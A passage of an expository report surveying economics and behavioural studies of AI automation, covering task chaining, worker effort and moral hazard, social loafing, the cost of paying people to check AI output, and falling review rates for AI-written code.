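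Demirer and colleagues don't claim that these relationships are causal. A language model supplied the order of the tasks, and ten other prompts gave similar main results but agreed only partly on the order. A larger limitation is that the data show people using Claude for neighbouring tasks but not whether anyone checked the output in between. Steps form a chain only if nobody does. When the researchers looked only at steps that Anthropic's data classed as automated, the effects of neighbouring steps were smaller and often not statistically significant. The evidence that AI use spreads to neighbouring steps is therefore stronger than the evidence that people stop checking between them.

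### Knowledge that links steps

In the chaining model, a person can step in anywhere as long as she checks the AI's output. But in practice, doing one step often teaches her things she needs for the next. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is one reason employers hire people for jobs rather than for single tasks.

Trammell, whose remarks make up most of Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, gives the example of a programmer who spends half her time writing code and half debugging it. Suppose each takes four hours. If an AI system takes over the writing, she saves those four hours but debugs more slowly because she didn't write the code herself. At 80% of her usual speed, debugging takes five hours and she saves only three hours overall. At half speed, it takes eight hours and she saves nothing.

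Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore does little for output. Workers go on doing some tasks that AI could do, because doing them provides the knowledge they need for the tasks it can't. Automating the remaining tasks has a much larger effect, since nobody then needs that knowledge to do the work. These links can therefore keep a whole task with a person at first and later favour handing over all of it. They have the same effect as the checks in the chaining model, but for a different reason. Better tools for passing work back and forth would help only if they also passed on what the person would have learned by doing the work.

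Trammell says that an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), found "basically just that", but the evidence is less direct than this suggests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that in their randomised experiment with 52 software developers, using AI while learning lowered later performance without it. Developers who delegated code generation or debugging to the AI scored far below those who stayed mentally engaged, although these groups were small and the analysis was exploratory. The experiment supports the premise that people learn less from work they hand over, but it doesn't measure how much longer an experienced programmer takes to debug AI-written code, which Trammell's example depends on.

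Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the lost time in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* They recorded the screens of 48 freelancers doing 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, with whatever tools they liked. When workers used AI within their usual way of working, their efficiency rose by 24.3%. When they had AI automate the work, they became 17.7% slower, largely because they spent more time verifying and debugging. The workers chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, and the tools date from 2025. Still, the result fits poorly with models in which people always pick the quickest arrangement, since some of these workers apparently handed over more work than was efficient.

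### The case for partial automation

Li and colleagues expect much less full automation where a firm pays for its own system, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as reaching good accuracy.

Li and colleagues estimate how much labour an imperfect AI system saves by treating a task as a set of classification decisions and measuring the uncertainty that the AI leaves. If the AI narrows 16 equally likely findings on a scan to two, a person has to answer one yes-or-no question instead of four. If decision time is proportional to uncertainty, that saves three quarters of the person's decision time. They applied this approach to 420 computer-vision tasks and asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work had to be. The results favoured a large AI share for simple tasks with few parts and a smaller one for complex tasks with many parts.

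Their conclusion differs from that of the chaining model mainly because of how each treats the handover to a person. In the example, the person starts exactly where the AI stopped and deals only with the remaining uncertainty. In a chain, she has to check the earlier steps, and under Trammell's argument she may also have to learn what she would have known from doing them herself. Partial automation is thus most plausible where the AI can hand back a short, self-contained question. A choice between two findings on a scan is closer to this than a disputed clause in the middle of a legal opinion.

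Gans gives another reason for people to keep part of the work. When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, she has more time and attention for the others. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can put more care into strategy, which makes her remaining work more valuable. This applies most clearly to a job with several separate tasks. When writing a single legal opinion, the lawyer may find it hard to plan the strategy without having read the documents.

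*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) is the most direct attempt to count how much work AI can take over completely. Two Claude models rated all 18,796 task statements in a recent version of O\*NET by how much of each task an AI agent could do. An agent here is an AI system that can use software, browse the web and work through several steps towards a goal. The models rated 2.4% of the tasks as fully delegable and 47.6% as partly delegable. They judged that AI could only assist a person step by step with another 24.1% and had no meaningful role in the remaining 25.9%.

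These figures are weaker evidence than they first appear against the idea that AI tends to take over whole tasks. The rubric calls a task partly delegable if a person has to do at least one essential step, or if she has to review and correct the work before using it. The second case is verified delegation, so the 47.6% includes tasks that the AI would do almost entirely as well as tasks that people and AI would share.

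Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared the models' ratings with human ones. A group led by one of the two researchers rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group judged 50 tasks fully delegable, but the models had rated 42 of those 50 as partly delegable. The researchers conclude that the disagreement is almost entirely about whether someone still needs to check the result.

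The ratings also depend on the model and its instructions. The two models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and for those the researchers used the lower rating in the index. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, the main model rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under a neutral instruction and 56.8% under one that described it as a coding agent with tools. The ratings are the models' judgement of what is technically possible and do not cover what employers would allow or pay for.

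The models were most likely to rate a task as fully delegable when they estimated it would take a person about 12 minutes, which fits the chaining model well. Very short tasks are often part of physical or personal work. Long tasks combine several steps, and a single step that needs a person is enough to stop the whole task from being fully delegable.

### How far agents get on their own

AI agents can now attempt much longer tasks than that. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR can't be more exact because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

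OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This doesn't show how much people did, since a one-line correction and an hour of rework could both count as an intervention.

An agent that fails half the time can still be worth using for a whole task. By the chaining rule, it needs two attempts on average, so handing over a 16-hour task saves time if each attempt takes less than eight hours to brief and check. But this again assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's success rate is an average over many tasks, and a model may succeed almost every time at some and almost never at others. If the task is one the model almost never completes, the person checks one failure after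 another and then has to do the work herself.

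## What happens to human effort when contributions cannot be told apart

An employer who sees only the finished report may have to pay more for careful work once AI makes a passable report easier to produce. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, show that the employer may then stop paying for careful work, even when it is worth more than it costs.

### The wage for careful work

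In the model, a worker can make a high effort, which always produces a good result, or a low effort, which produces a good result with probability *q*. High effort is discretionary, so the firm can pay her only according to the result. The firm can refuse to pay for a bad result but can't fine her for one.

Suppose the firm pays a wage for a good result and nothing for a bad one. A careful worker always gets the wage. A careless one gets it with probability *q* and saves some effort. The worker will therefore be careful only if:

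wage ≥ (cost of high effort − cost of low effort) / (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 0.6, a careless worker still gets the wage 60% of the time. Care affects her pay only the other 40% of the time, so the wage has to be two and a half times the cost of the extra effort. The firm can instead accept low effort and pay a fixed wage that just covers the cost of that effort. Either way, the worker has to end up with at least her *outside option*, which is what she would have if she turned the job down.

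Suppose a good result is worth 120 to the firm, *q* is 0.6 and the worker's outside option is 0. High effort costs her 30 and low effort costs her 10. The wage for careful work is then 20/0.4, or 50. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of high effort to 28 and of low effort to 4. Both kinds of work are easier, but the gap between their costs has grown from 20 to 24, so the wage rises to 24/0.4, or 60.

| Job | Average output | Wage | Firm's profit | Worker's gain after effort |
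|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, before AI | 120 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Low-effort, before AI | 72 | 10 | 62 | 0 |
| Careful, with AI | 120 | 60 | 60 | 32 |
| Low-effort, with AI | 72 | 4 | 68 | 0 |

With AI, the firm's most profitable choice changes from paying for high effort to offering the low-effort job. Its profit falls from 70 to 68 and the worker's gain falls from 20 to 0, even though AI has made her work easier. The loss arises only because the firm can't see how hard she works. If it could, it would pay her 30 for high effort before AI and 28 afterwards, and its profit would rise from 90 to 92.

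The result depends on AI lowering the cost of acceptable work by more than the cost of careful work. Fahn and colleagues base this assumption on studies of writing, customer support and similar work, where AI mostly helped people reach an acceptable standard. If AI cut both costs by 6, the wage for careful work would stay at 50 and the firm would keep the careful job. If AI mainly made care easier, say by tracing each claim in a report to its source, the wage would fall. The model's warning therefore applies more to tools that produce a quick draft than to tools that help a person get the details right.

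A firm is also less likely to switch to a low-effort job when the worker has good alternatives. If her outside option were 10, the low-effort job would have to pay 14 and would leave the firm only 58. The firm would keep the careful job at a wage of 60, and she would have 32 after accounting for her effort, compared with 20 before AI. Fahn and colleagues extend the model to the whole labour market and find that these effects can reinforce each other. When careful jobs become less profitable, firms post fewer vacancies, workers' alternatives get worse, and more firms switch to low-effort jobs.

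### Why AI spreads even when both sides lose

The firm in the example would keep AI out if it could, but it may not be able to, because a worker can draft a report with a chatbot without anyone noticing. At the old wage of 50, she gets 20 from careful work without AI, 22 from careful work with AI, and 26 from low effort with AI. She therefore uses the AI and stops being careful, and the firm's profit drops to 42 until it changes the job. She would do better if she could credibly promise not to use AI, but the firm couldn't check whether she kept the promise.

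Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that suggests such use is common. Only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to language models, while over 90% had employees who used personal AI tools for work.

Sometimes the firm gains and only the worker loses. If a good result were worth 110 instead of 120, the firm would still switch to the low-effort job, but its profit would rise from 60 to 62. The firm would therefore choose to introduce AI, and the worker would still lose 20.

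### Paying for the machine's success

A worker can also benefit from an AI system's work without doing any more herself. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models a financier, such as a bank or an investment fund, whose project consists of many tasks. The financier gives each task to a worker or to a machine that costs nothing to use. The financier can see who has which task but not whether the worker makes an effort, so it pays her a bonus only if the project succeeds.

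Suppose the machine's tasks add 30 percentage points to the chance of success. The worker's tasks add 25 points if she makes an effort, which costs her 5, and nothing if she doesn't. A bonus of 20 for success is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, since 25% of 20 is 5. With effort, she expects 55% of 20, minus 5, which is 6. She would expect the same 6 without effort, because the machine alone gives her a 30% chance of the bonus.

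If a better machine adds 34 points, her gain rises to 6.8, although her own work hasn't changed. Colliard and Zhao call this the *free-riding effect*. The better machine makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so the same bonus is worth more to her.

The financier can avoid paying the bonus by giving every task to the machine. Suppose the machine would add only 10 points on the worker's tasks, and success is worth 80:

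| Points added by the machine's original tasks | Financier's choice | Chance of success | Worker's gain | Financier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Keep the worker | 55% | 6 | 33 |
| 34 | Keep the worker | 59% | 6.8 | 35.4 |
| 36 | Use only the machine | 46% | 0 | 36.8 |

At 36 points, the financier drops the worker, even though she is much better than the machine at her own tasks. The machine has improved only at tasks it already had, but that improvement has made the worker's bonus too expensive. The chance of success falls, and so does the combined gain of the worker and the financier.

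Although the work in this example is easy to divide, the difficulty of dividing the credit can be enough on its own to give the machine the whole project.

Colliard and Zhao also consider a worker who decides which tasks to give the machine without the financier knowing. Suppose a task costs her 1 in effort and adds 5 percentage points to the project's chance of success if she does it, or 3 if the machine does. She will do it herself only if the bonus for success is at least 50, because her effort adds two points to what the machine would achieve. If the machine improves to 4 points, the bonus has to be at least 100, which is more than the project is worth. The financier therefore lets her hand over some tasks that she would do better. As the machine improves further, the financier has less reason to pay her to do tasks herself, which can lower her pay.

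### When more help lowers output

Workers may put in less effort even when there is no employer to hide this from. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to make, given her skill and the help she gets from AI. Skill, effort and AI assistance add up to a total input. More input raises output, but each further unit adds less, while every unit of effort is equally hard for her. She therefore works until the total input reaches a certain level. If the AI contributes three more units, she contributes three fewer, and output stays the same. Once her effort has fallen to zero, more help from the AI raises output.

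In this basic version, AI saves effort and never lowers output. Aouad and colleagues then show two ways in which it can.

AI can lower average output by reducing the number of skilled workers, even if it doesn't lower output at any level of skill. Suppose novices produce 10 units with or without AI, because they use it to do less themselves, while experts produce 16 without AI and 17 with it. If half the workers are experts, average output without AI is 13. But novices become experts by making an effort, and existing experts gradually lose their skills. If AI reduces novices' effort so much that only 35% of workers are experts, average output falls to about 12.5.

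The paradox arises only if skill depends strongly on effort, relative to how much AI adds to output, and fades quickly. It also assumes that workers ignore how their choices today affect their future skill. The paradox disappears if people learn at the same rate however much effort they make.

The second way AI can lower output is by failing after a worker has relied on it. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to a worker, or 0.8 after subtracting the effort of doing it herself. An AI system does the whole task 90% of the time and contributes nothing otherwise. If she has to choose her effort before she sees the AI's output, she will rely on the AI, because that gives her 0.9 on average. Average output then falls from 1 to 0.9. If the AI worked only 70% of the time, she would do the task herself and output would stay at 1.

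Aouad and colleagues find that output can fall in this way when the benefit of extra input drops off faster and faster, as it does when a task is nearly finished. A more capable AI always raises output if the drop-off slows as input grows, or if the worker can see exactly what the AI has achieved before she decides how much to do. In the example, a worker who could see this would do only the 10% of tasks on which the AI failed.

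As in the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker who relies on the AI is better off, and an employer or client who values the output more than she does bears the loss. But if she loses skill, she may later regret not having learned more.

### Three reasons for doing less

In all these models, people put in less effort because it no longer benefits them. People could also do less because they are inattentive. They carry out the steps of checking a document, and may believe they are trying hard, but take in less of it. Or the work may lose its meaning, so they care less about doing it well even though the pay and difficulty haven't changed.

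The right remedy depends on why people put in less effort. A higher reward for good results should help if they are deliberately saving effort, but it may do much less for people who already think they are being careful. If the work has come to feel less meaningful, an employer may need to change what each person contributes.

People tend to make less effort in a team than alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, note that the tendency is stronger when nobody can identify individual contributions, when a partner performs well and when the partners' work overlaps. All three conditions can apply when a person works on the same document as a capable AI system.

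### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek and colleagues looked for social loafing in people working with a robot. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. The images were blurred except in a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board each participant inspected and for how long.

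In the experiment's team condition, participants were told to double-check boards that an industrial robot had already inspected, and they saw the robot's marks on images of the boards. In the other condition, participants saw the same images without marks and believed the robot was working separately on other boards. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but in the last 80 the robot missed five of the 24 defects.

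People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people working with the robot. Yet both groups inspected almost the entire surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot kept searching the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

This fits inattention better than a deliberate decision to do less, although a person could choose to concentrate less while still moving the mouse. Paying participants for each missed defect they found would help distinguish these explanations. If detection improved, at least some of the inattention was under their control.

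The study also can't show that having a partner caused the difference. People working alone had already found many defects, while those working with the robot had spent three quarters of the task looking at boards on which it had marked every defect. The people working with the robot may have missed more because they had less practice or had learned to expect no defects beyond those it marked. Participants had also signed up for either a study of human-robot collaboration or one of visual inspection, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

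An earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe gives clearer evidence of saved effort than the robot study, in which people went on searching. Two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

The partner's reliability seems to matter too. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, earlier research found no social loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and a poor partner could lead people to work harder. This would make sense if people adjust their effort to how much it is needed. But inattention could produce a similar pattern, because seeing a partner's errors also reminds people to look carefully.

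### The effect of an AI label

A label alone may also change how much people contribute. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) ran the same experiment in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants all rated the same three slogans for a campaign to encourage people to drink more water. The researchers randomly told them that either a marketing professional or AI-powered marketing software had written the slogans. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan.

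About 26% of participants did so. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% of the average. Most of the effect came from the Dutch sample, where the share fell by about 4.5 points. In the American sample, the estimated fall was less than one point and not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the Dutch one.

Help from AI usually complicates such comparisons, but nobody received any here, so the label couldn't have made the task easier. Participants also couldn't use the AI to hide a lack of effort, since anyone who skipped the question had plainly contributed nothing. The result is therefore poor evidence about how people act when their effort is hidden, but better evidence that people's view of their own role affects what they do.

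Participants may have made less effort because the task felt less meaningful. They rated its meaningfulness on a seven-point scale, and the AI label lowered these ratings by about 0.08 points in the combined sample. That is a small change, and it doesn't establish that loss of meaning reduced effort. Participants may instead have thought that a campaign with AI software didn't need their ideas. If so, admiration for the AI's work doesn't explain it, because they rated the slogans lower when they believed AI had written them and had less trust in the AI's ability to write good ones.

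Another experiment suggests the opposite. As Nikolova and colleagues report, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans a short story by GPT-4, telling some that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Participants could then do transcription work to read the ending. Among those who did, people who had seen the AI label transcribed about 19% more words. This comparison leaves out everyone who declined the work, and transcribing is quite different from offering an idea. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an AI label generally makes people try less.

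Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* suggests that lower motivation might help explain why AI's large productivity gains in experiments haven't yet appeared across the economy, but acknowledges that its experiment doesn't test this. The experiment measured a single optional contribution, and a person who doesn't volunteer a slogan may still do her paid work carefully.

### Groups that kept contributing

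People don't always put in less effort when an AI system joins the work. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks (2026) had seven groups of four people brainstorm and evaluate ideas on the chat platform Discord with help from a chatbot. Some participants left the effort to the AI, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The researchers conclude that AI doesn't inherently increase social loafing, and that its effect depends on how people see and use it.

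Seven groups are too few to show how common either response is. The task was also easy to contribute to, because anyone can add an idea to a list without reworking the ideas already on it. It is harder to add to a finished legal opinion without reworking what is already there.

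## Why checking a finished whole is costly and tends to weaken

Many organisations let an AI system write the opinion or the code and rely on a person to catch its mistakes. A person can check the finished work even when they can't easily add to it. But checking takes a lot of effort when the task is indivisible, and the reviewer gains less from that effort as the AI improves.

### What the reviewer is missing

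A senior lawyer who reviews a junior colleague's opinion has usually seen an outline, and she knows what kinds of mistakes he makes. If an AI system wrote the opinion in one go, she has only the text. The system may have misread a fact at the start and built a well-written argument on that mistake, and the argument will look sound throughout. To find the mistake, she has to check the opinion against the source documents.

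She can also ask her colleague why he set aside a particular case. An AI system will answer the same question, but its answer is new text that may justify the paragraph without describing how the system arrived at it. A colleague can invent reasons afterward too, but he risks his reputation if she finds out.

If the lawyer had done the work herself, she would also know things that the text leaves out. She reviews more slowly when she hasn't read the file, just as Trammell's programmer debugs more slowly when she didn't write the code. If she had read the file, she would notice that the opinion ignores one awkward letter, but a reviewer who sees only the opinion can check each statement in it and never learn that the letter exists.

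She could look for such gaps by watching the process, including which documents the AI opened and what it tried and dropped, instead of comparing the finished product with the facts or a standard. She might see in seconds from a log that the AI never opened the letter. But the log of a long task can be longer than the product, and an orderly process can still lead to a wrong conclusion. For some tasks, the product is much easier to check than the process. For example, anyone can check the solution to an equation by putting it back in.

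*Incentives for Digital Twins* (2025) defines *verifiability* as how well a non-expert can judge the quality of an AI system's output, and *editability* as how easily a person can improve it. Most people can tell whether they like a generated picture, but they may struggle to change one detail of it. Anyone can change a sentence in a legal opinion, but changing the reasoning is harder, and few clients can tell whether the advice is right. Verifiability probably matters more than editability for whether anyone checks. In Huang and colleagues' model, a better ability to find errors changed who checked a good deal, while easier repairs hardly changed it.

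### When a colleague becomes a machine

Colleagues also monitor each other without being asked, and a firm can lose this monitoring when it replaces one of them with AI. Suppose two people work on a project one after the other, and the firm sees only whether the project succeeds. The chance of success is 90% if both make an effort, 60% if only the second does, and 30% if neither does. Making an effort costs the first worker 6.

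If the second worker can see that the first was careless, he may stop trying as well, because his own effort would achieve less. If he does, the first worker's carelessness lowers the chance of success by 60 percentage points, and a bonus of 10 is enough to keep her careful. If the firm replaces the second worker with an AI system that always does its part, her carelessness lowers the chance by only 30 points, so the bonus has to be 20.

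The AI in this example never shirks, yet it makes the remaining person's effort more expensive for the firm. The firm could have the AI report poor work to a manager, but the manager would have to judge the reports. The effect is also weaker if the second worker would have quietly fixed the first one's mistakes, as conscientious colleagues often do.

### Skill that fades without failures

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work, or at least to recognise when it is wrong, and that ability fades without practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who keeps up her skill by working through cases in which the AI fails. To keep it constant, she has to work through at least this share of all cases herself:

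share = *γ* / (*φ* × *π* + *γ*)

Here *π* is the AI's failure rate, *φ* is how fast she learns from failures and *γ* is how fast unused skill fades. If *φ* is twice *γ*, she has to work through 83% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. For radiology, the paper puts the share at more than 90%. A hospital that followed this advice would save little labour by using AI.

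These figures assume that she learns nothing from checking a correct output. When the paper drops this assumption, the required share still rises as the AI improves, unless she learns exactly as much from a correct output as from a failure. But the rise can be very small. If she learns half as much from a correct output, the share in the example goes from about 48% to about 50%. She then still needs a lot of practice, but the amount barely changes as the AI improves.

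### The human-AI contracting paradox

Even a skilled reviewer may stop checking if her employer can't see whether she does it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call the resulting problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*: the more reliable the AI is, the more a firm has to pay to keep a person checking it.

A simplified case makes the arithmetic clear. An AI system produces an item that contains an error with probability *e*. Checking the item costs the reviewer 5 in effort and finds any error. The firm can't see whether she checks, so it pays her only if no failure appears afterwards. If she checks, she gets the pay for certain, minus 5. If she doesn't, she gets it with probability 1 − *e*. She will therefore check only if:

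pay ≥ 5/*e*

Suppose a reviewer is paid only if the finished work is correct, and checking it takes effort she values at 5. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the firm has to pay her 50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the firm has to pay 500, because she would still be paid 99 times in 100 without checking.

Checking is worthwhile for the firm and the reviewer together if it costs less than the failures it prevents. If checking an item costs 5 and the error rate is 1%, this is true once a failure costs more than 500. But the firm compares the cost of failures with the reviewer's pay. It will pay 500 per item only if a failure costs more than 50,000, since 1% of 50,000 is 500.

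| AI's error rate | Pay needed per item | Checking is worthwhile if a failure costs more than | The firm pays for it if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 5% | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 500 | 500 | 50,000 |

A tenfold drop in the error rate raises the pay tenfold and cuts the benefit of each check by the same factor, so the threshold in the last column rises a hundredfold.

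Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways firms may respond: they may put off adopting the better AI, use it without effective checks and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable system. The last response follows from the same numbers, because the less reliable AI can cost the firm less. If a failure costs 10,000, the AI that errs 10% of the time costs the firm 50 per item with a reviewer who checks. The AI that errs 1% of the time costs 500 per item with checks, or 100 in expected failures without them.

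In the simplified case, the reviewer either checks fully or not at all. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort finds more errors, with diminishing returns. If her pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct result, the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort is at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort. Random spot checks don't avoid this. In the simplified case, if only half of all failures are discovered before she is paid, the pay at a 1% error rate rises from 500 to 1,000.

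More complicated pay rules help, but Yin and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on accuracy, the pay still grows without limit as the error rate, *p*, approaches zero. The minimum they prove for these rules grows much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p* if the reviewer doesn't mind risk. Going from a 10% to a 1% error rate doubles that minimum instead of multiplying it by ten.

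A firm with many similar items can pay less per item by judging them together. Suppose it gives the reviewer 100 items, each with a 1% chance of an error, and pays her only if none of them fails. If she checks nothing, she has a 37% chance of being paid. A payment of about 789 for the batch is then enough to make her check everything. That is roughly 8 per item, not much more than the 5 per item that covers her effort. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000 items, the firm again has to pay over 500 per item for a batch of 100, and it has to judge about 10,000 items together to get back to 8.

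This works much better for invoices than for legal opinions. A lawyer who reviews two opinions a week needs a year to reach 100, and a flaw in an opinion may not surface until a court reads it. The paradox is therefore most serious for large, infrequent tasks, which are often indivisible.

Knowledge at Wharton also points out that checking costs less when the AI's weaknesses are predictable. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, but all its errors fall in a tenth of cases that the reviewer can recognise in advance, the error rate in that tenth is 10%. The firm can pay 50 for each case in that tenth and leave the rest unchecked, so 100 items cost 500 instead of 50,000. But this too requires separate cases, which a single legal opinion doesn't have.

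The paradox also depends on the firm being unable to punish the reviewer. If she had to pay 500 for every failure, she would check at a 1% error rate for a fee of 5. Few employees could or would accept such a penalty, but a professional who might lose her licence faces something similar. Many people also check because they care about the result. Fear of a penalty and concern for the result both lower the pay a firm needs to offer, though concern for the result also leads to less checking when errors are very rare. Higher pay can also backfire. In the image-classification experiment by Holstein and colleagues, static incentives, which didn't adapt to the case at hand, led participants to behave strategically in ways that defeated the incentives' purpose.

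### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The best-known test of whether better AI makes people less careful is an earlier field experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose whom to interview. The job was in software engineering, and the recruiters had to judge candidates only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so he could score every decision against a known answer.

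He randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, a high-performing one, a lower-performing one or none, and told them which kind they had. The recruiters were also rewarded for accuracy. Those with the higher-quality AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI. They spent less time and effort on each application and more often simply accepted the AI's recommendation. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI also got better at working with it over time.

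Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter follows the AI when its signal is clear enough and otherwise works out the answer herself. Suppose half the candidates are good, working out an answer always gives the right one, and the effort cancels out a fifth of what a correct decision is worth to her. With an AI that is right 65% of the time on its own, she decides correctly 98.6% of the time, because she rarely relies on it. With one that is right 75% of the time, she decides correctly only 96% of the time. Her accuracy recovers when the AI is very good, reaching 98.8% with one that is right 97% of the time. As in the model of Huang and colleagues, the harm occurs when the AI is accurate enough that people rely on it but still makes too many errors for that to be safe.

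Inattention can't explain all of the experiment's results. The more experienced recruiters drove them. These recruiters improved on the lower-quality AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with the higher-quality AI. When the AI was perfect, their habit of thinking for themselves hurt them, because they could be wrong only by rejecting its advice.

Popular accounts go further. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that the recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". Lower accuracy while using an AI isn't the same as lost skill, which would show up in a test without the AI. The recruiters also judged one candidate at a time with a recommendation in view, which is easier than finding an error in a 40-page document.

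Newer experiments support parts of the argument. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but also gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing beyond the benefit of dividing the cases this way. Like the clerk's sorting of invoices, this policy works only where the cases are separate.

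In a large randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, AI agents handled customer chats under human supervision. According to The Commonplace, a newsletter that summarises research, the agents shortened chats, but customer ratings fell unless people stepped in early and put in a lot of effort. This is evidence that the timing of human involvement matters and that a late check is a poor substitute for taking part. It doesn't establish whether supervisors would become less attentive if the agents were more reliable.

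These newer studies also don't use 2026 agents to repeat Dell'Acqua's comparison of better and worse AI. His recruiters also knew how good their AI was, whereas people in ordinary jobs have to guess. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that these guesses affect where workers put their effort, and so whether a better AI improves the joint work. A reviewer whose view of AI is two years out of date may check more than the model predicts.

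### More output than people can read

In practice, AI also increases the number of items a reviewer has to check, which the discussion so far has held constant. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that execution is becoming abundant and fast, while verification, defined as the capacity to know whether the work done is what was intended, still depends on human attention. It calls the growing difference between the two the Measurability Gap. It also argues that each firm finds it rational to release work it hasn't verified, so the shortfall in verification spreads through the economy, and that firms are meanwhile cutting back the apprenticeships that train future verifiers.

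The best data on this come from software development, because developers leave a record of reviews. They usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague can read and approve before the change joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

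After ten months, the company had nearly doubled its output per person, and AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. The additional pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers hadn't simply split the same work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests. People reviewed 68% of them, down from 89%, while an automated tool reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. When people did review, they increasingly approved without comment.

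If output exactly doubled, these shares mean that people went from reviewing 89 out of 100 pull requests to reviewing 136 out of 200. They reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody else had read rose from 11 to 64, almost sixfold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of fixes after merging both stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or the human reviews that disappeared had rarely found much. The faults may also take longer to appear, since many of the AI-written changes were only months old. He and colleagues treat the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limits on AI spending. They are fairly confident that AI caused the rise in output, but their comparisons between AI-written and other pull requests show only correlations.

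Data from open-source projects suggest something similar, but differences between developers complicate the comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, a share that held steady over the period. The typical share for pull requests with AI was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so much of it seems to come from a limited number of very active people. Among the most heavily automated developers, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools spread, so their work was already reviewed less often.

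*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Over two thirds came from people who didn't own the code they were changing. Without AI, changes by these outsiders took longer to get through, but with AI they got through faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. Some of this may be because outsiders use AI mainly for small fixes. But if the tasks are comparable, projects are checking changes less carefully when the author is less familiar with the code.

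### One engineer and half a million lines

The most extreme case so far is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, partly because he was tired of worrying about crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He also discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so he is an interested party.

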